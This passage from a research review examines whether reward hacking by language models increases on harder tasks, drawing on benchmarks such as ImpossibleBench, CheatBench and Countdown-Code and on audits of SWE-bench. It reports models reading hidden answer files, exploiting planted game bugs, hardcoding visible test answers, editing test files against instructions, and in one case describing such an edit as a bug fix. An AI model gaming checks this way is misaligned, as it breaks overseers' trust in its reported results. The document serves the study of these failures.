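The fourth claim is that hacks make up a larger share of the passes on hard prompts. Researchers can also test this without training anything, by making a task harder for the same finished model and counting the hacks. The claim holds only if h, the chance of passing by an exploit, falls more slowly than q, the chance of passing honestly, as the task gets harder.

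### Harder tasks with the same exploits

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted exploits in three single-player games so that a program could detect their use. The model could browse a simulated file system that contained a file with the answer and a buggy copy of the game's source code. In Wordle, a word-guessing game, the bug added letters from the secret word to any guess that was too short. In Tower of Hanoi, it let the player put a large disk on a smaller one, and in the 15-puzzle it let the player swap any two neighbouring tiles. Each game had five difficulty levels.

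| Game | What changed | Easiest level | Hardest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wordle | Guesses allowed | 6 | 2 |
| Tower of Hanoi | Disks to move | 3 | 7 |
| 15-puzzle | Random moves in the shuffle | 5 | 50 |

Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, played each game ten times at each level, for a total of 750 games. For most models and games, hacking rose steadily with difficulty. In one Wordle game with two guesses, a model read the source code, wrote that it would exploit the bug, and then also opened the answer file.

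With ten games per setting, a single hack moves the rate by ten percentage points, so the overall trend is more reliable than any one curve. Some of the rise in Tower of Hanoi could also come from accidental rule-breaking. Three disks take at least 7 moves and seven disks take at least 127, so a weak player has more chances to make a mistake in the longer game. Wordle doesn't have this problem, because its harder levels allow fewer guesses.

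Roth and colleagues also count any reading of the answer file as a hack, although the basic prompt mentioned the file system and didn't forbid exploring it. They acknowledge that a model might open a file out of curiosity. Explicitly forbidding hacks lowered the hacking rate in all five models but didn't bring it to zero.

Thaman (2026) ran a similar comparison in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, using more realistic tasks such as cleaning data and searching server logs. The hard version of each task added misleading files, had two to ten times as much data and set tighter limits on time and memory, but it offered the same shortcuts. A typical honest solution took 23 tool calls on the hard version and 12 on the standard one. All 13 models hacked more often on the hard tasks. The table shows results for some of these models.

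| Model | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| Average of all 13 models | 4.6% | 9.2% |

The direction is more trustworthy than the exact figures. Thaman describes ten instances of each task type, with six steps each, so a single hack in those 60 steps would give a rate of 1.7%. Yet the paper lists rates as low as 0.3% for individual task types.

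Thaman also linked tasks into chains, where each task needed the previous one's output. Hacking jumped when chains reached five tasks. The fifth task was also the first that the grader checked against data the model couldn't see. So both the amount of work and uncertainty about whether honest work would pass may encourage hacking.

### Hacks as a share of passes

Both of these experiments count hacks per attempt, including some hacks that earned nothing. The fourth claim is about hacks per pass, which *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* gives enough detail to calculate. In addition to training two copies of a model with different graders, the paper tested finished models on 1,000 of the train tasks at 20 levels of complexity. A response counted as a shortcut if it passed the weak grader but failed the strict one.

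Across all models, they found 40 shortcuts in the ten easier levels and 458 in the ten harder ones. One small model, GPT-5 Nano, produced about three-quarters of them. Without it, the count would still rise from 4 to 128. Dividing each model's shortcuts by everything that passed the weak grader gives the hacked share of passes:

| Model | Levels 1–5 | Levels 6–10 | Levels 11–15 | Levels 16–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
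| GPT-5 Nano | 0% | 17% | 83% | 96% |
| GPT-5 Mini, high reasoning effort | 0% | under 1% | 11% | 35% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 1% | 1% | 10% | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 0% | 2% | 1% |

This is the closest thing to a direct measurement of the fourth claim, and the results fit the claim for three of these four models. The exception is GPT-5, which solved half of the hardest tasks legitimately and almost never hacked the rest. The 58% for Olmo is rough because it comes from only about a dozen passes.

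The earlier worked examples assumed that h stays level as tasks get harder. For GPT-5 Nano, h rose from 0% to 74%, mostly because honest reasoning failed to find the rule more often, and partly because the model became somewhat more likely to take a shortcut when it failed. At levels 6–10, it failed on 26% of tasks and took a shortcut on 57% of those. At levels 16–20, it failed on 97% and took a shortcut on 76% of those.

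However, difficulty alone doesn't produce shortcuts. GPT-4o solved only 1% of the hardest tasks but never took a shortcut. Neither did any other model that the researchers classify as trained without verifiable rewards, though for closed models that classification is a guess. Two Olmo 3 models that were trained with verifiable rewards took no shortcuts either.

GPT-5 Mini shows the same pattern with its weights unchanged. At low reasoning effort it solved 8% of the hardest tasks and took no shortcuts, while at high effort it solved 44% and took 59 shortcuts. It had more chances to use a shortcut at low effort because it failed more often, so it probably needed more time to think of one.

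### When the exploit gets harder too

Roth and colleagues tested this ability separately by keeping Wordle the same and making the answer file harder to find. The versions ranged from one where the prompt gave the file's location to one where the file was encrypted and hidden among decoys. Hacking fell as the search got harder. Two of the five models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5, hacked in every game when the prompt gave the location and in none when they had to look for the file.

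A harder task can therefore increase hacking, because honest work fails more often, or reduce it, because exploits may also be harder to find or carry out.

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, report a case where the hacked share fell on harder tasks. They first used GRPO to train models on arithmetic puzzles. The model returned its solution and the file that tested it, so it could rewrite the test to accept anything or change the target number to one it could reach. Only two of eight models learned to hack from reinforcement learning alone. Several others learned to hack after imitating solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2% of which cheated. One of these eventually hacked 96% of the puzzles.

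Khalifa and colleagues then gave three of the trained models ordinary coding problems with up to three visible tests each. A separate model flagged solutions that hardcoded the expected answers. The table gives flagged solutions as a share of those that passed the visible tests.

| Model | HumanEval (easier) | LeetCode (harder) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 41% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 38% | 14% |
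| Qwen3-8B | 17% | 10% |

For the first model, hacks became about six times rarer relative to other passes. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that hacks are harder to carry out on LeetCode. That isn't obvious for hardcoding, since returning three memorised answers takes no more skill on a hard problem. The tests may matter more. In one HumanEval example, both visible tests expected the answer 1, so a program that always returned 1 passed. In a LeetCode example, the expected answers were 3, 5 and 5, so no program that always returned the same number would pass.

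The flagging model also left out programs that passed the visible tests because of ordinary bugs. These count as hacks under the broader definition and may be more common on harder problems. The comparison is good evidence that deliberate hacking doesn't always increase with difficulty, but the problems differed in type as well as difficulty. Roth and colleagues and Thaman ran cleaner tests by varying the difficulty within the same type of task.

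### Tasks with no honest solution

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) used coding tasks that no honest solution could pass. It altered the tests of existing tasks to contradict the written instructions, either by changing one expected answer or by adding a test that conflicted with another. The prompt told the model to follow the instructions and report any faulty test, so every pass was a hack.

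GPT-5 passed 76% of the software-repair tasks with one changed answer and 54% of those with conflicting tests. It passed 2.9% of a set of single-function programming problems with one changed answer.

Zhong and colleagues found that the easier the original software-repair task was, the more often models cheated on its impossible version. Greater difficulty can't make honest passes rarer, since q is zero on all of these tasks. But it can make cheating harder, because a model may need to understand a large codebase before it can get around the tests.

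The way the models cheated supports this explanation. When one expected answer was wrong, OpenAI's models usually wrote code that handled that case separately. The code still had to pass the other tests, so the model had to solve most of the original task. For hacks like this, h falls along with q as tasks get harder. The Claude models usually edited the test file, which requires less of the skill needed to solve the task.

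Instructions also had a large effect. On the single-function problems with conflicting tests, a stricter prompt cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1%. On the software-repair tasks, giving GPT-5 a way to stop and ask for human help cut cheating from 54% to 9%. A pass/fail grader in training gives no reward for reporting a faulty test, so it would reinforce cheating and discourage reporting.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) excluded 54 of 348 software-repair tasks with one changed answer and 66 of 348 with conflicting tests, because the benchmark's changes had broken the test files. The original cheating rates are therefore approximate.

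Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, used similar problems to study teams of AI agents. Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone, but 30 of 68 lone agents cheated when told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Agents also cheated more after seeing others try honestly and fail. The rate was 14% among agents who saw six teammates fail and 0% among those with no record of earlier attempts. The problem was equally hard in both cases, so seeing honest work fail can be enough to increase hacking. Claude Opus 5.5 instead reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, even after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

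When a test is plainly wrong, it can be unclear whether a model is cheating or making a repair. In the 600 runs of *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), a Qwen model edited the test file 18 times against instructions and described the edit as fixing a bug. To avoid this ambiguity, *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) leaves out obviously impossible tasks. It gives agents difficult tasks that look possible, such as designing a protein or proving a conjecture, and includes clues to material that an honest worker wouldn't use.

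Average cheating scores for nine agents ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. On a matched set of tasks, the older GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of the clues than newer models and cheated less often after finding one. The newer models' greater ability to find exploits therefore explains only part of the difference. Phan and colleagues list task difficulty among the factors still to investigate, so their scores don't show how cheating changes as the same task gets harder.

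### Grader faults on problems that strong models fail

Hard tasks may also have worse graders. The best evidence comes from two audits of software-repair benchmarks built from real changes to public code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers the 138 problems, out of 500, that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

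Most of these faults make the grader reject correct solutions. In 35.5% of the reviewed problems, the tests required a particular implementation. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't specify.

OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 tasks. AI agents and a researcher reviewed the flagged tasks and judged 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Engineers who reviewed the same tasks judged 249 broken (34.1%).

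Neither audit compares hard tasks with easy ones. The engineers didn't review the 362 SWE-bench Verified problems that o3 solved consistently, so we know only that the overall share of faulty problems is at least 16%. The 59.4% is also partly a result of selecting problems that o3 didn't solve consistently, because a grader that rejects correct solutions makes any task look hard.

In training, such prompts would end up among those the model hasn't mastered, as in the earlier calculation with 30 faulty prompts in 1,000. They are dangerous when honest solutions fail but other responses pass.

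OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't call for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. Training on such a problem would reward a model for having seen the answer before.

Graders that accept bad work matter more for the safety argument, but these audits were poorly suited to finding them. If a model can reliably exploit a grader, the task looks solved, so a review of failures will miss it. The filter for SWE-Bench Pro also relied partly on records of failed attempts. Even so, for 9.4% of the benchmark, the most common issue engineers identified was that the tests let incomplete solutions pass. The AI-assisted review put the figure at 4.1%.

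Finding more of these faults requires checking solutions that passed. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) did this for 30 large programming tasks, from a data parser to an operating-system kernel. Leading agents passed nearly all the visible tests but did worse on hidden tests that combined the same features, and the gap between the two was larger for smaller models. There is decent evidence that graders wrongly reject solutions on many of the tasks that strong models fail, but no comparable audit has checked whether wrong acceptances become more common as tasks get harder.

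### Tracing the behaviour back to training

A finished model that hacks more on hard tasks could have learned exploits from prompts of medium difficulty, or from a few cheating examples like those Khalifa and colleagues used. It could also have found the exploit during the test by reading the files available to it. Any of these could happen even if easy prompts kept giving a signal throughout training.

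DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share the same architecture and initial training, but on Thaman's standard tasks V3 hacked at a rate of 0.6% and R1-Zero at 13.9%. R1-Zero went straight from initial training to reinforcement learning, while V3's later training relied mainly on example responses. The gap suggests that reinforcement learning matters, but the models' later training also differed in other ways, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how training handled all-pass groups.

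Developers rarely disclose whether they dropped, replaced or permanently removed groups in which every response got full reward, but Olmo's developers report removing easy prompts before reinforcement learning and using a version of dynamic sampling to train the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3. That model took no shortcuts on the 1,000 train tasks, so this kind of filtering doesn't inevitably produce them. Olmo 3.1, which had more reinforcement learning in the same setup, took 13. Without a version trained for just as long on unfiltered prompts, there is no way to tell whether the filtering contributed to those 13 or the extra training alone caused them.
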